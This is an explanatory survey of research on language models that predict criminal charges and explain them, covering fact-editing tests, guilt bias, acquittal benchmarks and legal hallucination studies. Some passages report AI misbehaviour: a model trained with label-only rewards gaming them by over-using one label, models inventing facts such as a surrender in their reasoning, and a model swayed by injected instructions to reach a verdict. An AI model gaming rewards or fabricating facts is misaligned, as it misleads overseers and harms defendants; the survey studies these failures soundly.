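The main dataset contains 11,478 pairs of Chinese cases. In each pair, one version establishes the charge and the other states a fact that defeats it, such as a psychiatric finding that the defendant could not control his conduct. A language model wrote the edits. Two law students independently reviewed each of the 12,564 candidate pairs, and a law professor decided the 1,492 on which they disagreed. The reviewers discarded 1,086 pairs, including some in which another act by the defendant would still have supported the charge, such as when an edit gives an innocent explanation for only one of three thefts.

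Qwen3-8B often failed to distinguish the two versions in each pair. It upheld the charge in both for 624 of the 1,147 pairs that Wang and colleagues set aside for development.

A smaller dataset of 270 cases uses only deletion, with better controls than the 2022 test. Its instructions forbid stating that a deleted fact did not happen. They also require that the remaining facts not imply the missing condition, which addresses the problem in the stabbing example above. Each case also has a comparison version that loses a similar amount of unimportant text but still supports the charge, so a model can't do well just by rejecting short descriptions.

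Wang and colleagues also rewrote 1,150 cases from their main test set with different amounts of evidence. Qwen3-8B upheld the charge in 97.7% of the cases when given the full facts, and in 93.8% when given only a sentence saying that the defendant was accused of the offence. If a model gives nearly the same verdicts without the facts, an explanation that cites particular facts would be hard to trust.

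When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the correct verdicts for the pairs, it corrected 96.3% of the original model's false convictions in the test pairs and kept all the matching valid convictions. But it also upheld the charge for all 1,150 bare accusations. Wang and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut from the way the pairs were made, perhaps convicting whenever it found no inserted excuse. A nearly perfect score on a fact-editing test is therefore weak evidence if the model was trained on the same kind of edit.

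### Does asking for reasons help?

*Which Changes Matter?* tests a larger model, GPT-5.2, by editing the facts of cases. The dataset has 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases, with edits to facts such as the defendant's conduct, role or mental state, or the amount of money. The model must list the provisions that apply after the edit. When the edit should have changed the list, GPT-5.2 got the new list exactly right 69.1% of the time.

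Another prompt told the model to identify the rules, match the facts to the elements and eliminate the alternatives before answering. This raised the figure only to 70.8%. A system that also used a logic program to check the facts against formal versions of the statutes reached 77.0%. Asking for a legal analysis therefore did little to make the answer depend on the right facts, and the external check helped more. This doesn't show that the analysis was unfaithful, since it may have accurately reflected a wrong reading of the law.

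The test also covers more than charge prediction. Some edits add a voluntary surrender, which brings in Article 67 on sentencing but does not change the charge. Edits to role and mental state matter more for the charge and seem difficult. Even the system with the logic program scored only 51.2% on the specific offence provisions in that group, although the group had just 24 cases.

GPT-5.2 also changed its answers when it should have kept them. When the researchers added misleading text with no legal relevance, such as an unrelated expert opinion or an instruction to reach a certain verdict, its answer stayed the same in only 5.7% of cases. This is another reason not to count every change of answer as a success, because a model that changes its answers this easily could score well on the 2022 measure even if the changes had nothing to do with what the edits meant.

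### Edited facts and four-step reasoning

In August 2026, Kang and colleagues tested the models from their JPO study, which write out their reasoning in four steps. In each of 500 Chinese cases, collaborators with legal training edited one decisive fact, such as the grade of an injury, the quantity of drugs or the amount of money. The test measured how often the models' answers changed in the direction the law requires.

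| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Correct updates |
|---|---|
| Before legal training | 43% |
| After fine-tuning on example reasoning | 61% |
| After the full JPO training | 83% |

This is a large improvement, but the model still failed to respond correctly to a decisive fact in about one case in six. Kang and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction. The test does not establish this, because it scores only the outcome and does not check whether the reasoning cites the changed fact. A model could pass by giving a longer prison sentence after an edit to the drug quantity, even if its reasoning discussed only the defendant's criminal record.

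The scoring is also lenient, because an update to the article, the charge or the sentence is enough. In one case from Kang and colleagues, Li pushed a neighbour during an argument and broke the neighbour's leg. The injury was minor on the forensic scale, and the charge was intentional injury under Article 234. Changing "minor" to "serious" would raise the sentence but leave the article and the charge the same. Edits like this test sentencing more than the choice between similar charges, and none of the three examples that Kang and colleagues give concerns intent.

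Part of the improvement may come from more accurate sentencing. From fine-tuning to full training, the model's F1 for charges rose only from 0.871 to 0.928, but its sentencing score rose from 0.422 to 0.551. The full training directly rewards accurate sentencing, so it could produce more correct updates without making the written reasons more faithful.

In Li's case, the sample output recommends a lighter sentence partly because Li surrendered voluntarily, but the printed facts don't mention a surrender. Because there is no surrender to delete, no edit to the facts could test whether this reason affects the recommended sentence.

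A more direct test would edit the model's reasoning and leave the case description unchanged. A language model generates each word from all the text before it, including its own, so its early reasoning steps can influence the final answer. A researcher could change "minor injury" to "serious injury" in the model's summary of the facts and let the model continue from there. If the predicted sentence stayed the same, the model probably took the severity of the injury from the case description rather than from its summary. This would help show whether the model uses its stated reasoning to reach the answer, which editing the case cannot show.

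### When the teacher starts from the answer

The teacher model that writes the example reasoning for this training already has the court's judgment. In early experiments, Kang and colleagues found that a teacher without further constraints started with the result and then explained it. They therefore told the teacher to go through the four steps in order, and later compared the two approaches.

| Teacher's instructions | Sentencing score after full training | Correct updates after full training |
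|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 0.522 | 60% |
| Four steps in order | 0.551 | 83% |

With the answer-first examples, the full training ended up slightly below the 61% that fine-tuning alone achieved with the ordered examples, probably because the smaller model got less practice in deriving an answer. An ordered example gives a fact, then the rule that makes it important, then the result. An explanation written backwards from a known result includes whichever facts suit that result, so the model mostly learns to make an answer sound justified. If the answer also comes first in the text, the reasons after it cannot affect it.

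The difference would have been easy to miss in an ordinary evaluation, because the sentencing score fell by only 0.029. A reader could also find both sets of examples equally convincing.

However, the teacher has access to the judgment under both sets of instructions. The comparison shows that the order of the examples affects how the trained model responds to edited facts, but not that the teacher's reasons led to its conclusion.

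### Equal accuracy, different faithfulness

Further training can also change how faithful a model's explanations are without much effect on its accuracy. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, October 2026) found this with LegalBERT on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights an applicant says the state violated. This task differs from charge prediction, and the explanations are highlighted words, not written reasons.

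To make the model fairer to different social groups, the team added a training penalty that pushes apart the vectors of words with opposite meanings related to warmth and competence, two common dimensions of stereotypes. They then used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, and checked whether the highest-scoring words were enough to reproduce that prediction.

The penalty did not make the predictions fairer. Macro-F1 fell slightly, from 0.670 to 0.656, within the normal variation between training runs. But the highlights became less faithful in all five runs. When the model received only the top 5% of words, its predicted probability moved by 0.170 on average, up from 0.128 without the penalty. A smaller movement means the highlighted words account for more of the prediction.

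El Kacemi and colleagues got much the same result when they repeated the training with the same words in random pairs, so the cause seems to be this type of penalty in general, not the stereotypes. LegalDuet also trains its model by pushing some vectors apart, but its vectors represent whole cases instead of single words. It would take a separate test to find out whether this makes its coloured clues less faithful.

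With the penalty, the probability moved by 0.160 when the model received the most important 1% of words and by 0.180 when it received the top 10%, although more of the right words should normally bring the prediction closer to the original. This suggests some caution about the size of the effect. Masking at least 90% of the words may disturb the retrained model in ways that have little to do with its reasons, and El Kacemi and colleagues leave open whether the model's reasoning changed. A fact-editing test on both versions would help answer that, because the model would be reading complete cases.

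## Cases in which an element is missing

The passenger who tried to return the wallet is innocent because one element of theft is missing. Chinese courts acquit almost nobody, so nearly every text used to train charge prediction systems describes a case that ended in conviction. A system trained on these texts learns to choose between offences, but not to detect when no offence was committed.

### Why the training data contain so few acquittals

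In 2024, only 418 people in Chinese public prosecutions (0.03%) were acquitted or found not criminally liable, according to Caixin's *Why So Few People Are Found Not Guilty in China* (2025). Dui Hua's *China’s 2022 Acquittal Rate Lowest in Two Decades* (2023) reports 631 acquittals among 1,431,585 defendants in 2022, or 0.044%. Courts acquitted 3,221 defendants between 2021 and 2025, 41.2% fewer than in the previous five years, according to Caixin's *Why China’s Plummeting Acquittal Rates Spook Entrepreneurs* (2026).

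A random sample as large as CAIL2018, which has nearly 2.7 million cases, would contain about 1,200 acquittals at the 2022 rate. A model that always predicted "guilty" would be correct in more than 99.9% of the cases.

Many weak cases end before trial. Prosecutors received 1.75 million people for review in 2025, according to Shan (2026), and charged 1.404 million, according to Huanqiu's *点名酒后“智驾”“人肉开盒”等新型犯罪 “两高”工作报告划重点*, a news report on that year's official figures. The two numbers don't cover exactly the same people, because some cases run into the next year. Huanqiu also reports that prosecutors did not arrest or charge 339 people because they had acted in self-defence. Cases that end before trial produce no judgment, so they can't appear in a dataset of judgments.

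Sources disagree about what the low acquittal rate means. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Data shifts highlight nation's rule of law advances* (2026) presents a 13.6% fall in acquittals and withdrawn prosecutions as a sign of better case handling. The legal experts in Caixin's 2025 analysis point instead to risk-averse courts and an evaluation system that ties prosecutors' performance to conviction rates. If the experts are right, some of the "guilty" labels in the training data are probably wrong, and a model that reproduces them will still score as accurate.

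The wording of the judgments adds to the problem, because a court that convicts someone of theft has reason to describe the taking, the value and the purpose, but less reason to discuss at length an excuse it rejected. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* argues that fact descriptions are biased towards guilt even in cases that end in acquittal.

### Innocent cases made from guilty ones

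Zhang and colleagues made artificial acquittals because so few real ones were available. Their benchmark from December 2024, LJPIV (Legal Judgment Prediction with Innocent Verdicts), starts from three existing sets of Chinese cases. A language model picks out the sentences that bear on guilt. In a random half of the cases, it then changes the facts so that the defendant is innocent.

Three fifths of the innocent cases lack an element of the offence. In one, the offence requires felling at least 10 cubic metres of timber, and the model reduces the amount felled to 3. In another fifth of the cases, the act is justified, for example as self-defence, and in the remaining fifth the defendant is not culpable, for example because they are too young. Five annotators checked random samples over five rounds and corrected mistakes, such as a fracture presented as a minor injury.

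Zhang and colleagues also turned the three-stage test into three questions for a model:

1. Which charge, if any, do the facts support?
2. Did the defendant act in self-defence or out of necessity?
3. Was the defendant under age, deaf, mute or blind, or unable to control their actions because of mental illness?

If the answers to the second and third questions are both "no", the verdict is the answer to the first. Otherwise the verdict is "innocent".

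The third question contains a legal error. Under Article 19 of the Chinese Criminal Law, a blind or deaf-mute person who commits a crime may receive a lighter punishment or none, but is still guilty. A system that went through all three stages would still acquit a blind thief, and its explanation would cite a true fact from the case.

DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal language model, got 61% of the guilty cases right and none of the innocent ones. A general model, Qwen2-7B, did better with the right questions:

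| How Qwen2-7B was used | Accuracy on 560 cases |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 29.8% |
| Direct question with a reminder about innocence | 35.2% |
| Three questions | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned on verdicts | 82.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the three questions | 87.0% |

The correct answer is "innocent" in half of the cases, so a model that always gave that answer would be 50% accurate. Asking the three questions alone gives accuracy barely above that, although it also improves macro-F1. The fine-tuned version looks much stronger, but on longer cases from another source its accuracy fell to 68.0% and its macro-F1 from 0.67 to 0.24.

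The artificial cases may also be too easy to recognize. In one, a husband chokes his wife to stop her from jumping off a building and continues until she stops reacting. He then locks her in the room because he fears someone might come in and hurt her. Few real defendants have a story like this, and a model can learn to predict an acquittal whenever it finds such an odd excuse.

### A defence lawyer at each stage

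OBJECTION, a system from September 2026, leaves the model as it is and adds a defence lawyer to the procedure. It first sorts the facts under subject, object, act and mental state. "Object" here means the victim or target, not the protected interest. The system then goes through offence elements, unlawfulness and culpability, with the same steps at each stage:

1. The model, in the role of judge, gives an initial answer with reasons.
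2. The same model, in the role of defence lawyer, reads that answer and writes the best defence it can, quoting the case facts. If there is nothing to say, it answers "No Objection".
3. The judge role receives both texts and gives a final answer. Its instructions allow it to adopt only defence points that are consistent with the facts.

If a stage ends in the defendant's favour, the system predicts an acquittal and skips the remaining stages. It also records that stage, so the user knows whether the acquittal is due to a missing element, a justification or a lack of culpability.

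The paper illustrates this with a Korean case from November 2019. The defendant had been playing cards at home with several people. A 76-year-old man lost money, left, and came back at about 2:26 a.m. with a knife. He threatened to kill the defendant and gave him slight cuts on the abdomen and elbow. Someone took the knife away and threw it onto a sofa. The defendant knocked the man down, pressed a knee on his neck and called the police, then called again six minutes later to ask why they hadn't come. The man kept struggling and threatening to kill the defendant. The police arrived at about 2:37. By then the defendant had knelt on the man's neck for about ten minutes, and the man died of asphyxiation.

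At the unlawfulness stage, the judge role first found no justification. It reasoned that the danger had ended once the knife was gone, and that ten minutes of pressure on an old man's neck went far beyond necessary defence. The lawyer role replied that the man was still struggling and making threats, that the two calls showed a wish to hold him until help came, and that the pressure lasted ten minutes because the police took that long to arrive. The judge role then changed its answer to "justified", citing the continuing danger and the lack of reasonable alternatives.

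The lawyer role improved the explanation by adding the phone calls, which the first answer had left out. But it also included the claim that the defendant had no other safe way to restrain the man, which the facts don't establish. "Someone" had taken the knife, so another person may have been there to help hold a 76-year-old. The judge role accepted the claim despite its instructions.

Under Article 21 of the Korean Criminal Act, excessive self-defence goes unpunished if the person acted out of fear or confusion at night. This would lead to the same verdict, and a lawyer might find it safer than arguing that ten minutes of pressure on the neck was justified. But the explanation would have to concede that the defence was excessive.

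### Fewer false convictions, more false acquittals

The paper's main measure is the false guilty rate, the share of innocent cases that a system predicts as guilty. It first tested each part of the system with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on the artificial cases from LJPIV:

| Method | False guilty rate | Guilty cases predicted innocent | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 29.6% | 70.4% | 0.48 |
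| With element schema | 56.1% | 21.8% | 0.60 |
| With three stages | 17.9% | 78.2% | 0.47 |
| With schema and three stages | 53.2% | 3.9% | 0.70 |
| With schema, three stages and lawyer | 10.7% | 33.9% | 0.78 |

The plain model predicted "guilty" in 29.6% of the innocent cases and 29.6% of the guilty ones, so its verdicts did not separate the guilty from the innocent. Adding the element schema raised both rates, to 78% for the guilty defendants and more than half for the innocent ones.

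The test set has 280 innocent and 280 guilty cases. Adding the lawyer to the schema and the three stages prevented 119 false convictions but caused 84 additional false acquittals. The paper argues that this trade is justified because a false conviction is irreversible, while a false acquittal can be corrected. This argument is more convincing in South Korea and China, where prosecutors can appeal an acquittal, than in the United States, where they generally can't.

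The lawyer's instructions largely determine the balance between the two errors. The false guilty rate was 55.7% when a neutral critic replaced the lawyer, and 31.1% with a softer version of the lawyer. Adding the lawyer to a model already fine-tuned on LJPIV made it acquit 98.9% of the guilty defendants. The paper describes the lawyer as a counterweight that moves the threshold for conviction, not as an improvement in reasoning.

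### Real acquittals from South Korea

For a more realistic test, the paper uses 3,412 judgments from South Korean trial courts, including 2,121 acquittals. The model fine-tuned on LJPIV had a false guilty rate of 82.9% on this test, compared with 16.7% for OBJECTION with Qwen2.5-7B. The fine-tuned model predicted guilt for only about half of the guilty defendants, so it was more likely to do so for an innocent defendant than for a guilty one. It had been trained on Chinese cases with invented excuses, and that training evidently didn't carry over to real Korean cases.

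The lawyer's effect varied a lot between models. Here the comparison is with the schema and three stages alone:

| Model | False guilty rate without lawyer | False guilty rate with lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5% | 16.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.2% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.7% | 58.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 76.8% | 62.0% |

The best result comes from one small model. The lawyer role made Llama worse and hardly changed GPT-4.1-mini. None of the five models is close to today's leading ones, so these figures are weak evidence of how much the role would help a current system.

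Many of the Korean courts acquitted for lack of proof, but a description based on the prosecution's charges may give a full account of a fraud without showing that the evidence was weak. This limits what any model can find in these texts. OBJECTION still predicted acquittal for 83% of the defendants whose offence the court found not established, though it may sometimes have done so for reasons unrelated to the court's doubts. Its F1 for the three-stage reasoning was 0.47 on the Korean cases, down from 0.82 on the artificial ones.

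The written reasons and the verdict can also contradict each other. OBJECTION with Qwen2.5-7B wrongly acquitted 404 guilty defendants, 370 of them at the offence stage. In roughly 68% of those 370 cases, the elements were satisfied according to the written reasoning but not according to the label.

Police investigators rated the lawyer's arguments in 50 cases and gave them an average of 4.42 out of 5, with 4.86 for staying within the facts. Having defence lawyers repeat the exercise would be useful, since they might judge the strength of a defence differently.

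### Cases that prosecutors dropped

Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, found real Chinese cases with missing elements by looking at an earlier stage. Before a trial, prosecutors review the file and decide whether to charge the suspect. Some of these decisions are public, and Lu and colleagues collected 4,630 of them, covering 190 charges, in a benchmark called PDP-Bench, published in May 2026. A model has to choose between four outcomes:

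- prosecution;
- no prosecution because the evidence is insufficient;
- no prosecution by statute, because the conduct is not a crime or the law excludes liability;
- no prosecution by discretion, because there was a crime but it doesn't need punishment.

The inputs include a list of the evidence, which most charge prediction datasets lack. Legal experts removed sentences that revealed the answer, such as a statement that the evidence was sufficient to establish the facts.

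Lu and colleagues tested seven models on this task and, for comparison, on the usual charge prediction task with 4,000 cases from CAIL2018. The first two score columns show macro-F1, and the others show F1 for each outcome. The prosecution score comes from a simpler version of the task with only two answers, prosecute or not.

| Model | CAIL2018 charges | PDP-Bench | Prosecution | Insufficient evidence | By statute | By discretion |
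|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

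All but the weakest model scored lower when predicting one of four outcomes than when predicting one of about 200 charges. The models did well on prosecutions and worst on the two kinds of case dropped by statute or by discretion. Only the statutory group directly concerns defences and missing elements. In the discretionary group, every element is present but the prosecutor decides that punishment is unnecessary, so an element-by-element explanation couldn't justify the decision.

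Part of the weakness arises because prosecutions greatly outnumber the other outcomes. Even a few prosecutions mislabeled as a rare outcome can outnumber the real cases of it. On a smaller sample with 25 cases of each outcome, Gemini's F1 for statutory cases was 0.85, up from 0.56, which suggests that it can recognize many of these cases when they are less rare. Its score for discretionary cases rose only to 0.66. More reasoning time and better prompts helped some models and hurt others.

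Gemini overlooked a missing element in the case of a village officer who invented records to claim 47,550 yuan in compensation for gas extraction. It treated the officer as a state functionary and recommended prosecution for corruption, which has a threshold of 30,000 yuan. The prosecutors decided that handing out this kind of compensation was not official state work. The officer therefore came under the rule for company staff, which has a threshold of 60,000 yuan, and had committed no crime. A form with the line "Subject: village officer" would be correct but would not show whether the officer was the kind of subject the offence requires.

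In another case, an official certified his nephew's sheep farm for a 100,000-yuan subsidy, although the farm did not qualify. Gemini inferred from the official's role in the application that he intended to take the money. The prosecutors found that the evidence did not prove this intent. The official denied it and had never possessed the money.

### Why rewarding the right label was not enough

Lu and colleagues then tried to correct the weakness by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. For each case, the model generated answers and received a reward if the format was correct and the label matched the prosecutors' decision, regardless of the reasons it gave. To give the model more practice on a difficult outcome, they increased that outcome's share of the 2,000 training cases from 25% to 40% and then 55%.

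Suppose 55% of the training cases have insufficient evidence. A model that gives this answer to every case has an expected reward of:

0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.55

It gets more than half of the available reward without reading any evidence. The results on PDP-Bench, where this outcome is rare, show how far the model had shifted toward this behavior. The table compares the original model with the version trained on data in which 55% of cases had this outcome. Precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it found.

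| Outcome | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| By discretion | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| By statute | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

After training, the model identified 91% of the cases with insufficient evidence, but about 92% of the cases it gave that label belonged in other categories. The reward did not distinguish between judging the evidence and repeating the label, and repeating the label was easier to learn.

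The statutory cases went wrong in a different way. The original model seldom gave this answer, so training had few chances to reward it. Lu and colleagues suggest rewarding the reasoning as well. This would work only if the grader could recognize good reasoning, which is difficult for the reasons given earlier.

### Memos that recommend prosecution

A tendency to assume guilt also appears outside China and outside systems trained on verdicts. For *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to write more than 140,000 legal memos about American arrests. They took 20 real police reports on shoplifting and drug offences and made a second version of each with a planted legal flaw. Eight flaws were minor, four moderate and eight severe. A severe flaw could be an unconstitutional search or a fact that removed an element of the offence.

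The prompts assigned the model to either the prosecution or the defence, and were either short or detailed. Each memo came with a score for how strongly the case should be prosecuted, with scores above the midpoint of the scale meaning that charges should be filed. On a 100-point scale, the detailed defence prompt averaged about 74 when no flaw was planted. Minor and moderate flaws lowered that average by only 4 to 6 points, and severe flaws lowered it by 35. With the short defence prompt, a severe flaw lowered the score by only about 15 points.

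The memos are more revealing than the scores. In one drug case, the memo noted "the fact that the substance did not test positive for cocaine" but still concluded that the prosecution would probably go ahead. That fact was decisive, because an element of possession is missing if the substance isn't an illegal drug. In a shoplifting case, the police report said that the suspects had paid for the items, but the memo did not account for this and treated the case as one of leaving the shop without paying.

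The comparison between prosecution and defence is less convincing. In the defence prompts, Pulvino and colleagues asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, and a defence lawyer may expect charges without thinking them justified. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also a very old model. They argue that newer models will have default leanings of their own, which is plausible, but their experiment can't show whether those leanings also favour prosecution.

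### A box for every element

These results suggest a problem with the format many systems use for explanations. A form with a box for each element can lead the model to fill every box. Under the heading "Mental state", the model may describe a mental state without checking whether the facts prove one, especially since nearly all the judgments used for training include such a description. The jump in the false guilty rate with OBJECTION's schema is consistent with this explanation, although the result comes from one small model.

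OBJECTION's extraction prompt sensibly tells the model to leave a field empty when information is missing, and not to infer it. Yet in the knife case, the field for mental state contained the two calls to the police, from which the paper infers that the defendant wanted only to restrain his attacker. That inference is reasonable and favours the defendant, but with other facts, the same kind of inference could just as easily lead to the conclusion that the defendant intended to kill.

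The verdict also has to change when an element is left blank. EJudge printed "Not Mentioned" for Wang's mental state in the fight over the taxi but still predicted intentional injury, and the models in the 2022 deletion test usually kept the charge when all the sentences about an element were deleted. A better form would list the facts for and against each element and mark the element as met, not met, or not established. It would permit a conviction only if every element was met, and it would need separate lines for self-defence, age and mental illness.

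In the case of the bus passenger, an ordinary form might contain "Mental state: intended to take the wallet", based on A picking up the wallet and getting off quickly. The better form would have to put A's wish to return it beside that entry, so a reader could see that the two conflict.

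## Legal errors inside convincing explanations

A form that lists the facts for and against every element makes gaps easier to see, but an entry can still read well while citing a rule that doesn't exist or putting a true fact under the wrong element. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) sorts such mistakes into 27 types. The benchmark covers Chinese law in general and tests agents, which are language models that can search statutes and use other tools before they answer.

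### Where the errors enter

Six kinds of error matter most for an explanation of a charge. The examples here are invented, but most build on cases described earlier.

| Error | Example | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| An invented or misquoted rule | "Robbery requires a relatively large amount" | The text of Article 263 |
| A fact not in the file | The passenger did not hand the wallet to the bus driver | The case description |
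| A real fact matched to the wrong element | The passenger got off quickly, which proves the purpose of illegal possession | The passenger's reason for getting off |
| A skipped element | A 15-year-old pulled off a necklace, so the charge is forcible seizure | The minimum age for that offence |
| A conclusion fixed first | "This is theft", followed only by facts that fit theft | The facts that the explanation leaves out |
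| An omitted second charge | A thief attacks the owner over an old quarrel, and the explanation covers only the theft | Any act in the description that no charge covers |

Invented rules are the easiest to catch, because anyone can look up an article number. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model citing Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles. It is harder to notice when a model cites a real article but leaves out part of the rule. An explanation might say that Article 269 turns theft into robbery when the thief uses violence at the scene. This omits the purpose the article requires, so a thief who attacks someone over an old quarrel would be wrongly treated as a robber.

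Zhou and colleagues distinguish between misstating a legal element and misapplying one that the model has stated correctly. In their main example of misapplication, from contract law, the model correctly writes that a party must have acted in good faith, but then treats the party as unaware of a problem that, according to the question, the party knew about. This kind of error is hard to see in a criminal case because the rule and the fact can both be accurate even when the link between them is wrong. For example, the passenger did leave the bus quickly, and theft does require a purpose of illegal possession, but the explanation connects the two incorrectly.

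Zhou and colleagues use the term "premature closure" for reasoning that starts from a fixed conclusion. In their example, a model settles on a charge before it has read all the facts, then cites only the statutes that support it. An explanation that opens with its answer counts as premature closure only if the model then fails to consider real alternatives, so that its reasoning only justifies the answer it already has. Guilt bias, described in the previous section, is one likely cause.

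However, this definition depends on the written reasoning. A model could settle on theft immediately and still write a balanced comparison with robbery, and a grader who saw only the text would find no premature closure.

### Correct answers with wrong reasons

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 3,414 questions. Each question has a checklist of possible errors, which legal experts verified. A language model used the checklist to examine the agent's whole record, including its intermediate steps. Even the best combination made at least one error in 89% of its answers.

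For questions with a fixed answer, Zhou and colleagues also counted errors in the reasoning behind correct answers. On average, 68% of correct answers had at least one substantive legal error in their reasoning, such as a misstated rule or a fact matched to the wrong element. The lowest rate was 61%, for one of the GPT-5.4 agents. Errors in the reasoning process, which include premature closure, affected 37% of correct answers on average, ranging from 7% to 85%. They do not report separate rates for premature closure or for mismatches between elements and facts.

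Fifteen of the 18 agents had tools for checking whether an article applies to a set of facts and whether a charge matches an article, but these tools didn't solve the problem.

The 68% figure probably overstates how often correct answers have bad reasons in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues kept a fixed-answer question only if six other models had each failed it four times. An agent that answers such a question correctly may have guessed from a short list of options, and a lucky guess is likely to come with bad reasons. The grader also reads every step, so an early mistake that the agent later corrected may still count as a bad reason.

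False alarms are another concern. The grader agreed with human experts on 86.9% of its decisions, which sounds high, but it checks each answer for up to 19 kinds of substantive error. Suppose it wrongly reports an error in 5% of checks, and 15 checks apply to an answer. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that a flawless answer gets at least one is:

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

More than half of all flawless answers would then count as flawed. The real false-alarm rate could be much lower, but a measure based on "at least one error" is very sensitive to that rate.

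The benchmark is more informative about which errors occur together. Zhou and colleagues measure this with lift, which compares how often two errors, s and t, appear in the same answer with how often they would do so by chance:

lift(s, t) = P(s and t) / (P(s) × P(t))

If one error appears in 10% of answers and another in 20%, they would appear together in 2% of answers by chance. A lift of 3 means they appear together in 6%. Errors about legal doctrine, such as misstated elements and omitted exceptions, tended to appear together, so a reader who finds one misstated element has good reason to check the others again.

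### Charges and reasons in generated judgments

*ChJGBench*, from November 2026, gives a clearer comparison between charges and reasons because it scores both in the same text. It includes 1,022 real Chinese criminal cases from 2019 to 2024. A model receives the opening sections and the court's findings of fact, then writes the court's reasoning and decision. Eight of the nine models scored between 0.96 and 0.98 for charges, but they did much worse on the legal basis and the reasons. These are the results for six of them:

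| Model | Charge | Statutes cited | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.974 | 0.746 | 0.738 |
| LegalOne | 0.973 | 0.718 | 0.714 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.970 | 0.687 | 0.758 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.973 | 0.642 | 0.702 |
| Grok-4 | 0.977 | 0.610 | 0.739 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 0.960 | 0.504 | 0.639 |

Grok-4 had the highest score for charges but one of the lowest for statutes. A user who chose a model by its charge score would learn almost nothing about the quality of the legal basis for its predictions.

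The charges may also have been easy to get right because a model could copy them from the text. Chinese criminal judgments normally name the prosecuted charge near the beginning, and courts usually convict on it. If the opening sections in the benchmark still contain that charge, a model could score well without analysing the facts.

The lower scores also have to be interpreted carefully. The statute score requires the exact article numbers that the court cited, and these can include sentencing provisions that have no effect on the charge. To score the reasons, a language model lists the main points in the generated and real judgments and compares every pair. Its comparisons agreed fairly well with human ones, with a kappa of 0.70, but a sound argument that the court did not use would still lower the score. A score of 0.74 therefore means that the two judgments often gave different reasons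 for the same charge, not that 26% of the generated reasoning is wrong. A lawyer would have to read both to know whose reasons were better.

### A surrender missing from the printed facts

One of the sample outputs that Kang and colleagues publish for JPO gives the right charge but a doubtful reason for it. It concerns Li, who broke a neighbour's leg with a push and was sentenced to 12 months for intentional injury.

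The model explains the case in four steps:

1. It lists the time, place, people, cause of the dispute, push and injury.
2. It cites Article 234 and writes that Li "intentionally pushed" the neighbour and caused a minor injury, which satisfies the elements.
3. It concludes that the charge is intentional injury.
4. It starts from a sentence of about a year, reduces it because Li voluntarily surrendered and confessed, and recommends 10 months.

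The printed facts do not mention a surrender or a confession. The model may have added them because many Chinese judgments discuss surrender in sentencing, or the paper may have printed a shortened version of the facts. In another of the paper's sample outputs, the model gives the compensation paid to a victim as 22,000 yuan, but the printed facts of that case mention compensation without an amount. The model could have invented both details or taken them from longer descriptions it received.

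The court's sentence is weak evidence that the surrender is invented. The model would have matched it by keeping its starting figure of about a year. But the court may have started from a higher figure and reduced it for a real surrender.

Two simple checks would flag these details without any legal knowledge. Every fact in the later steps should appear in the list of facts in step 1, and every fact in that list should match a passage in the case description. Li's surrender fails the first check because it appears only in step 4. The 22,000 yuan is in the model's list but fails the second check because it matches no passage in the printed description.

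The scores printed with Li's case give no sign of the problem. The model received full marks for the article and the charge, and 0.61 for the sentence:

exp(−3 × |10 − 12| / 12) ≈ 0.61

A reader who looked only at these scores would conclude that the model had made a modest error in sentencing.

Step 2 has a less obvious gap. The charge requires an intent to injure, but Li may have meant to push the neighbour without meaning to hurt him. The facts do not include how hard he pushed or what he expected to happen. Without an intent to injure, he might have committed no crime, because Article 235 of the Criminal Law punishes negligent injury only if the injury is serious, and this one was minor. The court evidently inferred the intent, perhaps from evidence that the summary leaves out. But the model uses the word "intentionally" to describe the push and then treats the intent element as satisfied.

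The description also begins with the words "The prosecution alleged". By the second step, the allegation has become an established fact.

### The charge that nobody mentions

An explanation can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out an offence. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that omits a bribery charge because it misses that the defendant is a state functionary.

JPO performed worse when a case involved more than one charge. In August 2026, Kang and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-7B version on 1,000 such cases, and its F1 for charges was 0.836, down from 0.928 on the usual test set. On 800 cases with several defendants, it was 0.724. They attributed 27.5% of the remaining errors to a missing secondary article and 21.6% to confusion between neighbouring charges. A secondary article may concern sentencing rather than a second charge.

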